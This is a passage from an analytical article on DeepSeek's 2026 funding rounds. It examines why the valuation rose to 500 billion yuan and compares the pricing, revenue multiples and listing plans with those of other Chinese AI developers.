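| 9 June | Press reports the advertisement for gigawatt-scale data centre staff |
| Mid-June | First round closes at about 351 billion yuan post-money |
| Mid-July | Press reports a second round at about 500 billion yuan |
| 30 July | Bloomberg reports the one-gigawatt plan |
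| 13 August | DeepSeek releases the finished V4-Pro and announces the price rise |
| Early September | Press reports the order for 160,000 Huawei chips |
| 10 September | DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash |
| 24 September | The Information reports annualised revenue of $1 billion |
| 22 October | Second round closes at 500 billion yuan pre-money |

DeepSeek was already asking for the second-round valuation in July, so the August price rise, V4.1 Flash and the $1 billion of revenue can't have set it. V4 and the ambition to build at gigawatt scale came before July, but first-round investors knew about both when they invested at a valuation of 351 billion, so neither explains why the valuation rose 43% in a month. V4.1 might even have weakened the case for a higher valuation, since its reported June release date had passed.

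A defender of the price could reply that investors pay for what they expect, and that some knew more than the public. First-round investors, who had privileged access to financial information, could have seen sales rising month by month. karozieminski reports that DeepSeek had also announced, some time before the August rise, that it would double its peak-hour prices, although it is unclear whether investors knew this by mid-July. If revenue was growing as fast as the later reports imply, a 43% higher share price was modest by comparison.

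This is plausible, and expected growth could justify a very high price, but the figures from the time offer little support for 500 billion yuan in particular. That is more than 600 times DeepSeek's annualized revenue for January to July, which was about 814 million yuan. Even at $500 million a year, the highest rate consistent with The Information's later report for the months before September, the multiple would have been 148.

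The later results are more useful for explaining why so many investors signed. Those who committed in late September or October could judge the July share price against another two months of sales, a price rise that customers had apparently accepted and a new model that developers were adopting quickly. The multiple had fallen from at least 148 to 74 while the share price stayed the same, so the shares looked much cheaper than in July. But better results can't account for all the extra demand, because the first round had already attracted far more money than DeepSeek accepted.

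## The case that scarcity, state support and a coming listing set the price

DeepSeek changed little between its two valuations. First-round investors signed at the end of May and completed the deal on 16 June, 虎嗅 reports. The filings show a valuation of about 351 billion yuan. By mid-July the company was seeking 500 billion, though it had released no major model in between. The finished version of V4 was due in mid-July, but only the smaller V4-Flash had reached public testing by the end of the month, according to 邹 (2026), in *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*.

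The conditions for buying DeepSeek's shares had changed more. Many investors had tried and failed to join the first round. A government fund had become a shareholder. On 17 June, the day after the first round closed, the Shanghai exchange published a rule that lets AI model developers list before they have much revenue. The argument that these conditions set the price requires evidence that they were new in July and could raise it by 43%.

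### More money than shares

A participant in the first round told 邹 that investors offered 100 billion yuan or more, and that at least 50 billion of it was turned away. Liang put in 20 billion of the round himself, so if all the offers came from outsiders, the amount turned away was closer to 70 billion. This unmet demand exceeded the target for the second round.

Such offers cost nothing to make, though. The total may also include the same money more than once if one backer approached DeepSeek through several fund managers.

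虎嗅 describes investors' attempts to get into the round. One put up 5 million yuan for an introduction to Liang and travelled to Hangzhou three times, but never met him and got the money back. A state-backed fund with 3 billion yuan to invest approached High-Flyer's executives, received a company email address and heard nothing more. 虎嗅 also reports that middlemen on social media offered allocations of doubtful origin for up-front fees of up to 17%.

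That fee gives a very rough idea of what scarcity was worth. Someone who pays 17% extra to buy at a valuation of 351 billion yuan is in effect buying at about 411 billion, which covers less than half of the increase from 351 billion to the July price. Nobody has shown that any buyer paid the fee, or that the middlemen had shares to sell.

DeepSeek also had its own reason to want a higher price, because more valuable options could help it keep staff. Ten of the V4 report's nearly 300 authors had left by the time it came out, and Liang told investors that a stable team was the one interest the company could not give up, 虎嗅 reports. At the second-round price, the new pool of staff options was worth about 25 billion yuan, up from 17.5 billion.

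### Why the price did not rise again

When commitments reached twice the target in the autumn, DeepSeek sold twice as many shares instead of raising the price. If excess demand pushed the price up in July, it should have done so again. In 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资追踪，LP称仍在动态变化* (2026), an investment banker gave two reasons for selling more shares. The company could make room for industrial investors who had missed the first round, and a large cash reserve would pay for years of research with fewer funding rounds later.

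Keeping the price at 500 billion yuan before the new money meant selling 17.4% of DeepSeek for 105.5 billion. At a pre-money valuation of 600 billion, the same investment would have bought 15.0%. The difference is worth about 15 billion yuan at the price investors paid, and most of it came out of Liang's stake. Investors might have refused to pay 600 billion, but a seller who wanted the best price would have asked for it.

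DeepSeek clearly cared who its investors were. Liang personally invited most of the firms in the first round, according to 虎嗅. In the second, a person who tried to invest through a special-purpose vehicle told 科创板日报 that they had not got in and nobody had explained why, which they had rarely seen in other deals. Newcomers may also have received a larger share of the round than DeepSeek first planned. In mid-October old and new investors were each to supply about half, but returning investors ended up with about 39%, though some of them may have wanted less.

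A wish for more industrial partners only partly explains this, because about 31 billion of the roughly 64 billion yuan that newcomers paid came from financial firms, which bring mainly money.

The price may have stayed the same for simpler reasons. Some investors had already signed term sheets, so charging later investors more would have meant selling the same shares at two prices within weeks. A company that plans to list also has reason to keep its last private price moderate, because if the shares later trade below that price, the newest investors lose money and recent staff options are worth little.

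Scarcity therefore explains why DeepSeek could ask for 500 billion yuan and get it, but not why it asked for that figure rather than 450 or 600 billion.

### What Beijing's backing could be worth

State support could make DeepSeek more valuable by improving its access to computing power, customers and the stock market. Officials can influence who gets land and electricity for data centres, and perhaps who gets scarce Chinese chips. State-owned companies are large potential customers. No company can list in mainland China without the regulator's consent.

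Access to chips could be worth the most to DeepSeek, because Huawei cannot make enough of them. But there is no evidence that officials have given DeepSeek priority for Huawei's chips, and China Mobile and China Telecom have not announced large orders for DeepSeek's models.

Government favour can help more directly with a listing. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's new rule requires an applicant's main products to be in a field that national policy supports. The applicant must also have a clear technical advantage or major research results, or lead a key national AI project. DeepSeek could probably qualify on its technology alone.

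A commentary in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* guessed in July that DeepSeek had opened the second round to bring in more state funds. This guess fits the later figures only loosely, because nearly all of the state's 27% share came from state-controlled companies rather than government funds. DeepSeek had also ignored a state-backed fund with 3 billion yuan to invest.

An effect of state support on the price is even harder to find. The national AI fund invested in June, so the first-round price already reflected its support. The reported valuation roughly doubled in the two weeks before the press named the Big Fund as a possible lead investor, but the Big Fund stayed out and the round still closed at a higher price.

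DeepSeek did not need state money to sell shares at the second-round price either. Without its state-backed investors, it would still have raised more than 76 billion yuan, 50% more than its original target. Private investors may have felt safer investing alongside China Mobile, but the investors named in August, when the price was already public, did not include any of the state-controlled companies. State support may well be part of why DeepSeek is worth hundreds of billions of yuan, but it doesn't explain well why the valuation rose between June and July.

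### The road to a Shanghai listing

Wu Qing, the chairman of China's securities regulator, announced the new listing route at a financial forum in Shanghai, according to DIGITIMES's *China opens STAR Market pathway for AI model firms amid funding race* (2026). The route extends the STAR Market's fifth listing standard to developers of large models. Shen reports in *Shanghai charts IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* that developers need an expected market value of at least 4 billion yuan and clear plans for making money. They must also have at least one model in large-scale use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Issues Review Guidelines on the Application of the Fifth Set* (2026).

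虎嗅 reports that DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million from January to July. A listing route that requires neither profit nor much revenue therefore suits the company, and 钛媒体 calls the rule practically tailor-made for it.

In a drafting note, the Shanghai Stock Exchange wrote that the regulator had said in June 2025 that AI companies could use the fifth standard, so the 2026 rule only filled in the details. DeepSeek might not need the fifth standard, because the STAR Market has long had another for companies with an expected market value of at least 3 billion yuan and revenue of at least 300 million yuan in the latest year. DeepSeek passed that revenue figure by July.

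DeepSeek had begun preparing for a listing by the time the new price became public. In mid-July 钛媒体 summarised foreign reports that the company was talking to accountants and banks, wanted its accounts ready by the end of December, and would file in late 2026 or early 2027.

DeepSeek began approaching investment banks in late August and then hired CITIC Securities, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek二轮融资增至1000亿元，投前估值约5000亿元* (2026), which cites Caijing. 郑 notes that a source confirmed to the National Business Daily that CITIC had been hired. Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, joined as chief financial officer in late September.

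Most reports date the listing only to 2027, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that DeepSeek was speeding up preparations for a possible listing early that year, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

Early 2027 looks too soon for trading to begin. A Chinese company must first go through "tutoring", in which a brokerage prepares it to list. On 9 September CITIC was examining DeepSeek's business but had not signed a tutoring agreement, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026). Tutoring normally takes at least three months, and the exchange's review follows. 科创板日报 reports only that outsiders expect the process to move forward in early 2027, which is probably more accurate.

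CITIC Securities also has about 8 billion yuan invested in DeepSeek, so it will help price the listing of a company it partly owns. That conflict makes its purchase weaker evidence of DeepSeek's value than a purchase by an unconnected buyer. The purchase is still some evidence, because even a 2% fee on a share sale of 60 billion yuan would bring in only 1.2 billion, much less than the 8 billion CITIC Securities has at risk.

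The listing plans also limited who could buy. A Chinese company normally cannot have more than 200 shareholders before it lists, and regulators count the people behind any fund set up to make a single investment toward that limit. 凤凰网科技 reports that the brokerage helped vet investors and asked some of these funds to register as blind pools, which raise money without saying in advance what they will buy. The limit gave DeepSeek a reason to refuse some buyers at any price, and it may account for some refusals that were unexplained at the time.

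### How much an expected listing adds to the price

An investor who expects a listing can calculate the market value DeepSeek would need to reach. Suppose someone buys at the post-money valuation of 605.5 billion yuan, wants a return of 15% a year and can sell after three years. The shares that exist today must by then be worth 921 billion yuan. If DeepSeek has also issued new shares that make up 10% of the enlarged company, its total market value must be about 1.02 trillion yuan.

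A better chance of a listing raises what this investor will pay now. Suppose the shares would be worth half as much if DeepSeek stayed private, because they would be hard to sell. If the chance of a listing then rose from 60% to 80%, today's price would rise by about 13%. The chance would have to rise from 40% to 100% to account for the whole 43%.

The June rule can't have caused such a jump, because regulators had opened the route in principle a year earlier. Liang's change of mind about listing may have mattered more, since the press reported the 2027 target in the same week as the new price. A listing is still the most plausible cause of the July rise among the three mechanisms, because it became more likely after first-round investors had signed. Under these assumptions, it explains perhaps a third of the increase.

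### Mania or patience

The South China Morning Post used the phrase "AI investor mania" in its headline on Jiang's July report. The 5-million-yuan introduction and the 17% fees fit that description. So does a dealmaker's remark to 邹 that pricing a large-model company is like pricing an option and has little to do with a financial model based on cash flow.

An option is a bet with a limited loss and a possible gain many times larger. If DeepSeek had a 5% chance of becoming worth 12 trillion yuan and were otherwise worthless, it would be worth 600 billion yuan today, ignoring the time it would take to get there. With a 3.5% chance, it would be worth 420 billion. Moving from the lower guess to the higher one raises the value by 43%, and no investor can tell the two chances apart. Prices based on such guesses can climb quickly when buyers encourage one another.

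The second-round investors do not look like quick speculators, and their defenders can point to the lock-up. People caught up in a mania usually hope to resell within months, but these investors probably have to wait until at least late 2029. Many are also industrial companies that could use DeepSeek's models or supply its data centres.

This is a good answer to the charge of speculation but a weaker one to that of overpaying, because a patient buyer can still pay too much. Some backers also have no industrial purpose. Korrun, for example, is a luggage maker that invested in Monolith's first-round fund. And a middleman who sells access for a fee profits immediately, whatever happens to the shares.

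The rival developer Moonshot provides better evidence against a general mania. People with allocations in its June funding round tried for days to sell them and found no buyers, 邹 reports. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 to worldwide attention, the same allocations were in demand and some holders of existing shares immediately raised their prices. Investors were evidently not buying every Chinese AI company. But one model changed their minds about Moonshot within weeks, and DeepSeek's price rose without such a release.

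### What would decide between the two explanations

Supporters of the business case and those who stress market conditions disagree on four points that better evidence could settle.

| Point in dispute | Business case | Scarcity, state support and listing | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 43% rise in July | Investors knew that sales were climbing | Buyers left over from June expected a listing | Monthly sales from May to July, and when investors saw them |
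| Doubling the round at one price | DeepSeek needed about 100 billion yuan for computing | DeepSeek wanted more partners and a safe price before listing | Its spending plan, and the dates of the term sheets |
| The value of state-backed investors | Their money buys the same computers as anyone's | They bring chips, customers or approval | Chip deliveries and contracts, compared with those of rivals |
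| The price after a listing | It follows revenue | It follows demand for AI shares, even if revenue keeps growing | Share prices once investors are free to sell |

The prospectus could make public much of the evidence on the first two points. A company that applies to list in mainland China must name the shareholders who joined in the previous 12 months and disclose why they invested, what they paid and how the parties set the price.

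## How the round compares with the funding of other Chinese AI companies

At least five Chinese developers of large models raised $2 billion or more between May and November 2026: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. Zhipu and MiniMax shares have traded in Hong Kong since early 2026, while Moonshot and StepFun sold shares privately. Their prices can help show whether investors paid an unusual amount for DeepSeek.

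| Company | Latest large fundraising | Amount | Value in summer 2026 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Second private round, registered in November | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) | 500 billion yuan ($74 billion) pre-money, July | 605.5 billion yuan ($90.7 billion) post-money, November |
| Moonshot | Private round, closed in July | 24 billion yuan ($3.5 billion) | 338 billion yuan ($50 billion) pre-money, 5 August | Unchanged in early September |
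| Zhipu | Sale of new shares, July | 27 billion yuan ($4.0 billion) sought | 358 billion yuan ($53 billion), 20 July | About 131 billion yuan ($20 billion), 24 November |
| MiniMax | New shares and convertible bonds, July | 14 billion yuan ($2.0 billion) | About 89 billion yuan ($13 billion), 18 August | 53 billion yuan ($7.9 billion), 7 December |
| StepFun | Private round, May | 17 billion yuan ($2.5 billion) | Up to 81 billion yuan ($12 billion), June | Not known |

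The conversions use 6.76 yuan to the dollar for the summer and 6.7 for November and December, with HK$7.84 to the dollar throughout.

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. Zhipu's July market value and MiniMax's December market value come from the stock exchange, as reported in 可杨's *智谱股价跌破1000港元关口* (2026) and 伊万's *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* (2026). Moonshot's figures come from unnamed people. StepFun's figure is the valuation its main investors proposed before a planned listing, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026).

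Zhipu's November value is an estimate based on the share price of HK$329.4 in 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026) multiplied by the company's July share count. The estimate is too low if Zhipu has since split its shares or issued many new ones. MiniMax's August value could be wrong for the same reason, because it uses the company's December share count.

### A record for the amount raised

Yicai Global called DeepSeek's second round the largest venture financing ever secured by a Chinese AI firm. By the amount raised, it is the largest by a wide margin. In May, StepFun's round of nearly $2.5 billion was set to be the largest yet for a Chinese model developer, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026). DeepSeek's first round was three times the size of StepFun's, and its second was twice the size of its first.

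Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, called the June round the biggest first-time raise by a Chinese start-up. The total included 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, but the 31 billion yuan from outside investors was still almost twice what StepFun had raised.

No rival comes close even when several of its rounds are added together. Moonshot raised $500 million in December 2025, more than $700 million in February, about $2 billion in May and $3.5 billion in July. That is at least $6.7 billion in eight months, or 42% of DeepSeek's second round. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gives Moonshot's total to date as over $5.5 billion, which is about the sum of the May and July rounds alone.

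Yicai Global, however, ties the record to DeepSeek's valuation, which would be wrong as a claim about value. *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (Feng, 2026) reports that Zhipu's market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June. That was about 860 billion yuan, well above DeepSeek's 605.5 billion, though Zhipu stayed at that level only briefly.

### Moonshot asked for the same 43% increase

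Moonshot is the closest comparison because it too is private, releases open models and raised money twice in quick succession. Its valuation had climbed even faster than DeepSeek's. *Kimi估值飙升至300亿美元，半年猛增6倍* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot was valued at $4.3 billion in December 2025, more than $20 billion post-money in May 2026 and $30 billion pre-money in June.

Moonshot's June round closed in late July at a $35 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in 信報's *月之暗面超額完成融資目標 估值2730億*. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) gives $31.5 billion for the same round. The two figures agree if the lower one is pre-money, because the round raised $3.5 billion.

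Moonshot then approached investors about another round at $50 billion pre-money, and had opened it by 5 August, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). That is 43% above its $35 billion post-money valuation in the previous round. DeepSeek's valuation, measured the same way, also rose 43%.

Moonshot handled excess demand in a similar way. It had wanted $1 billion to $2 billion in the June round but took $3.5 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). (The headline figure is in Singapore dollars.) The pre-money valuation rose only from $30 billion to $31.5 billion. DeepSeek's decision to sell more shares at a fixed price therefore looks less unusual.

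But Moonshot had a better reason to raise its price. It released Kimi K3 on 17 July, between pricing its June round and asking for $50 billion, while DeepSeek had no comparable release. The $50 billion figure reached the press about a week after DeepSeek's did, so it can't have inspired DeepSeek's price. If one company influenced the other, DeepSeek probably influenced Moonshot.

The agreement between the two prices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same investors backed both companies. Tencent and IDG Capital own shares in each, and Meituan, China Mobile and CPE joined Moonshot's May round before they invested in DeepSeek, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). If these firms were too optimistic about Chinese AI, both prices would be too high. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation also came from a round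 that was still unfinished in early September, whereas DeepSeek's investors did buy shares at a valuation of 500 billion yuan.

### Zhipu and MiniMax were falling

By contrast, the stock-market values of Zhipu and MiniMax fell. On 17 June Zhipu was worth $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion, Jiang reported. Zhipu's value had fallen 44% by 20 July, and MiniMax's about a quarter by 18 August. In mid-June Zhipu was worth nearly twice as much as DeepSeek, based on the $52 billion valuation of DeepSeek implied by the stock-exchange filings. A month later DeepSeek was seeking a valuation 40% higher than Zhipu's market value.

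Investors in private rounds were paying more for Chinese AI companies while investors on the exchange were paying less, so a general rise in prices can't explain DeepSeek's July price.

Part of the fall was specific to Zhipu. The economist 盘和林 told 可杨 that the earlier rise had been exaggerated because only a small portion of Zhipu's shares could be traded after its listing. On 8 July, investors became free to sell another 25.68 million shares, or 5.76% of the company. 可杨 also attributes the fall to a worldwide drop in technology shares and the arrival of Kimi K3.

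第一财经 offered a broader explanation in August. When Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong, they were the only pure model developers on the exchange, so investors paid a premium for their shares. By the summer, Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to list there, OpenAI and Anthropic had filed to list in the United States, and new models were coming out almost weekly, so the premium was shrinking.

Investors' willingness to pay for scarcity elsewhere in the industry supports the view that scarcity helped set DeepSeek's price. Scarcity may help DeepSeek less in 2027. If it lists after Moonshot, StepFun and the large American companies, its shares will have more competition than Zhipu's had in January. A Shanghai listing would protect DeepSeek from some of that competition, because mainland investors cannot buy foreign shares freely. However, 可杨 reports that Zhipu was also planning to add a mainland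 listing.

The decline had gone much further by late autumn. Zhipu's shares fell from about HK$1,000 on 18 August to HK$329.4 on 24 November. A share split could account for some of that, but MiniMax's fall suggests that most of it is real. MiniMax's market value, which a split would not change, was 55% lower on 7 December than in mid-June. It had been lower still a few days earlier, before the shares rose more than 17% on 4 December, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026), and another 12% by midday on the 7th.

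On these figures, DeepSeek's post-money valuation in November was about 4.6 times Zhipu's market value. DeepSeek's share price had not changed since July, but the price of the alternatives had fallen, so DeepSeek had become much more expensive by this measure.

It is less clear whether DeepSeek's investors could have known that when they signed. Zhipu was still worth $66 billion in early September, and DeepSeek's round closed on 22 October. Some of the collapse may have come in the four weeks after the round closed.

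Zhipu's own July share sale shows how badly an investment made that month could turn out. The company was seeking HK$31.4 billion, according to *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* (Cao, 2026). The shares released on 8 July imply that Zhipu then had about 446 million shares, and its market value and share price on 20 July imply about 466 million. If Zhipu sold those 20 million extra shares for HK$31.4 billion, buyers paid almost HK$1,600 each. By 24 November they would have lost about four-fifths of their money on paper, again assuming no split.

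DeepSeek's investors have seen no such loss, but they also have no daily price that could show one.

### Value divided by revenue

Dividing each company's value by its annual revenue gives a rough comparison of how expensive the companies are that accounts for differences in sales. For DeepSeek in October, $74 billion divided by $1 billion gives 74. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (yearly income from subscriptions and regular customers at the current rate) reached $300 million in June, according to *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Dividing Moonshot's $50 billion value by that figure gives 167.

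| Company and date of the value | Value | Annual revenue | Value divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, July | $74 billion | Under $500 million, annualised | More than 148 |
| DeepSeek, October | $74 billion | $1 billion, annualised from September | 74 |
| Moonshot, August | $50 billion | $300 million, June rate | 167 |
| StepFun, June | 81.2 billion yuan | About 1.2 billion yuan, expected for 2026 | 68 |
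| MiniMax, August | $13.2 billion | $233 million, first half of 2026 doubled | 56 |
| MiniMax, December | $7.9 billion | $233 million, first half of 2026 doubled | 34 |
| Zhipu, July | 358 billion yuan | 724 million yuan, 2025 | 494 |
| Zhipu, November | 131 billion yuan | 724 million yuan, 2025 | 181 |

At first sight, DeepSeek was fairly cheap by October. Its valuation per dollar of revenue was less than half of Moonshot's and about the same as StepFun's.

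However, the revenue figures come from different dates, which matters a lot when sales are growing this fast. Zhipu's multiple is so high mainly because it is based on 2025 revenue. If revenue grows by 132% in 2026, as it did in 2025, it will reach about 1.68 billion yuan, and the multiples will fall to 213 for July and 78 for November. Moonshot's June revenue figure predates Kimi K3, so its multiple in August was probably below 167.

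MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026 (Cheng, 2026, *MiniMax revenue surges 283% as enterprise adoption increases*). DeepSeek had $70.7 million in the first seven months, but sought a valuation more than five times MiniMax's market value. That valuation was over 600 times DeepSeek's revenue for those seven months, while MiniMax's market value was 56 times its first-half revenue.

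By September DeepSeek's revenue was about $83 million a month, more than four times MiniMax's monthly average for the first half of the year. DeepSeek's valuation therefore looks ordinary next to its rivals' only because of revenue that came in after it had set that valuation.

DeepSeek lost less relative to its revenue than MiniMax or Zhipu. It lost about 1.5 yuan for every yuan of revenue from January to July. MiniMax lost $358 million in the first half, or about $3.10 for every dollar of revenue, based on the figure in Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss*. Zhipu's adjusted loss for 2025 was 3.18 billion yuan, or about 4.40 yuan for every yuan of revenue. These losses do not all use the same accounting definition, but the gap is wide. A company that loses less on each sale can reasonably be valued at a higher multiple, which is probably the best argument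 that DeepSeek deserved a higher multiple than MiniMax.

### What shareholders get elsewhere

The terms of DeepSeek's round were more unusual than its price. In July, Moonshot asked its investors to approve a Hong Kong listing by shareholder resolution, whereas DeepSeek's partnership investors have no vote on whether, when or where it lists.

MiniMax's founder also has extra voting power, but less than Liang. The company's stock name, MINIMAX-W, ends in the letter that the Hong Kong exchange uses for companies with weighted voting rights, while Zhipu's does not. Some shares in these companies can carry up to ten votes each. A founder who held 10% of such a company, all in ten-vote shares, would have 53% of the votes, compared with Liang's 99.6%.

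Founders' stakes are harder to compare. Liang still owns about two-thirds of DeepSeek after its two rounds. TechNode calls Moonshot's latest round its G round, which normally means a company has already sold shares many times, so Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, is unlikely to own close to two-thirds.

Investors in the listed companies can also sell their shares sooner. Most of the Zhipu shares released from lock-up on 8 July belonged to cornerstone investors, who commit to buying a large block of shares in a listing and agree not to sell them for a set period, in this case about six months. DeepSeek's second-round investors will probably have to wait about three years.

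State-backed money is common in the industry, so DeepSeek's 27% is less striking than the rise from 2% in June. StepFun's earlier backers include a Shanghai state investment company and Xiamen ITG, a trading group controlled by the city of Xiamen. The Hong Kong government's investment company joined them in May. China Mobile invested in Moonshot months before it put 8 billion yuan into DeepSeek. Press reports on these rounds list the investors but not how much each invested, so a comparable percentage can't be calculated from them.

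### Hong Kong or Shanghai

Of the five companies, only DeepSeek plans to list first in Shanghai. Mainland exchanges give a company access to domestic savings but little foreign money, while Hong Kong is open to investors from anywhere, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). Companies that China sees as national champions usually list on the mainland first.

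For a while Moonshot was in less of a hurry to list than DeepSeek is now. According to 李, Yang told staff in December 2025 that the company could raise more money privately than on an exchange, and that listing was not its goal. In July Moonshot told investors that it could list within six months. Demand for Kimi K3 and V4 had by then strained computing capacity at Moonshot and DeepSeek respectively. Both founders changed their minds within a year, which suggests that the cost of computing matters more here than either man's personality.

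Moonshot needs approval from mainland China's securities regulator for its Hong Kong IPO, and after regulators introduced new rules, it had to dismantle the overseas holding company through which it had raised money, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. StepFun also dismantled its offshore structure, and it converted to a joint-stock company in April.

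Chinese technology companies set up overseas holding companies mainly so that foreign funds can invest in them. Moonshot's backers include HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital. DeepSeek never needed foreign money, so it has no overseas holding company to undo, which makes a Shanghai listing simpler. It raised a record amount without any visible foreign investors, although Chinese start-ups once depended on them for their largest rounds.

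DeepSeek's shares could also trade at a higher price in Shanghai than in Hong Kong. Mainland companies listed on both exchanges have usually traded higher in Shanghai, and its STAR Market has few large AI developers. Investors who expected this in July had a reason to pay more for DeepSeek than for Zhipu or MiniMax, whose shares had already fallen in Hong Kong. But they can't sell until their lock-up ends, and the price could fall before then. MiniMax reached HK$1,330 in March, about two months after listing, and was at HK$293 by August.

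### ByteDance and Alibaba

The comparison leaves out ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest AI developers, because nobody can buy a share in their AI work alone. ByteDance funds its Doubao models with money from advertising on its video apps, and Alibaba funds Qwen with money from online shopping and cloud computing. Neither has to sell shares in a model business to pay for computers, so there is no funding round from which to value that business, and Alibaba's market value also includes its shops and warehouses.

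DeepSeek's record 105.5 billion yuan would cover about ten months of Alibaba's planned spending or eight months of ByteDance's. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, or about 127 billion a year. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of about 160 billion yuan for 2026. Either company may have raised its budget since, in which case the money would cover less time.

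DeepSeek does not have to spend as much as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose data centres also serve video, shopping and cloud customers. But those two companies can spend a similar sum the next year out of their profits, while DeepSeek would need far more revenue or another sale of shares.

The gap with the leading American companies is even larger. OpenAI announced a $110 billion private round in February 2026, about seven times the size of DeepSeek's, and Anthropic was worth nearly $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November, 每日经济新闻 reported.
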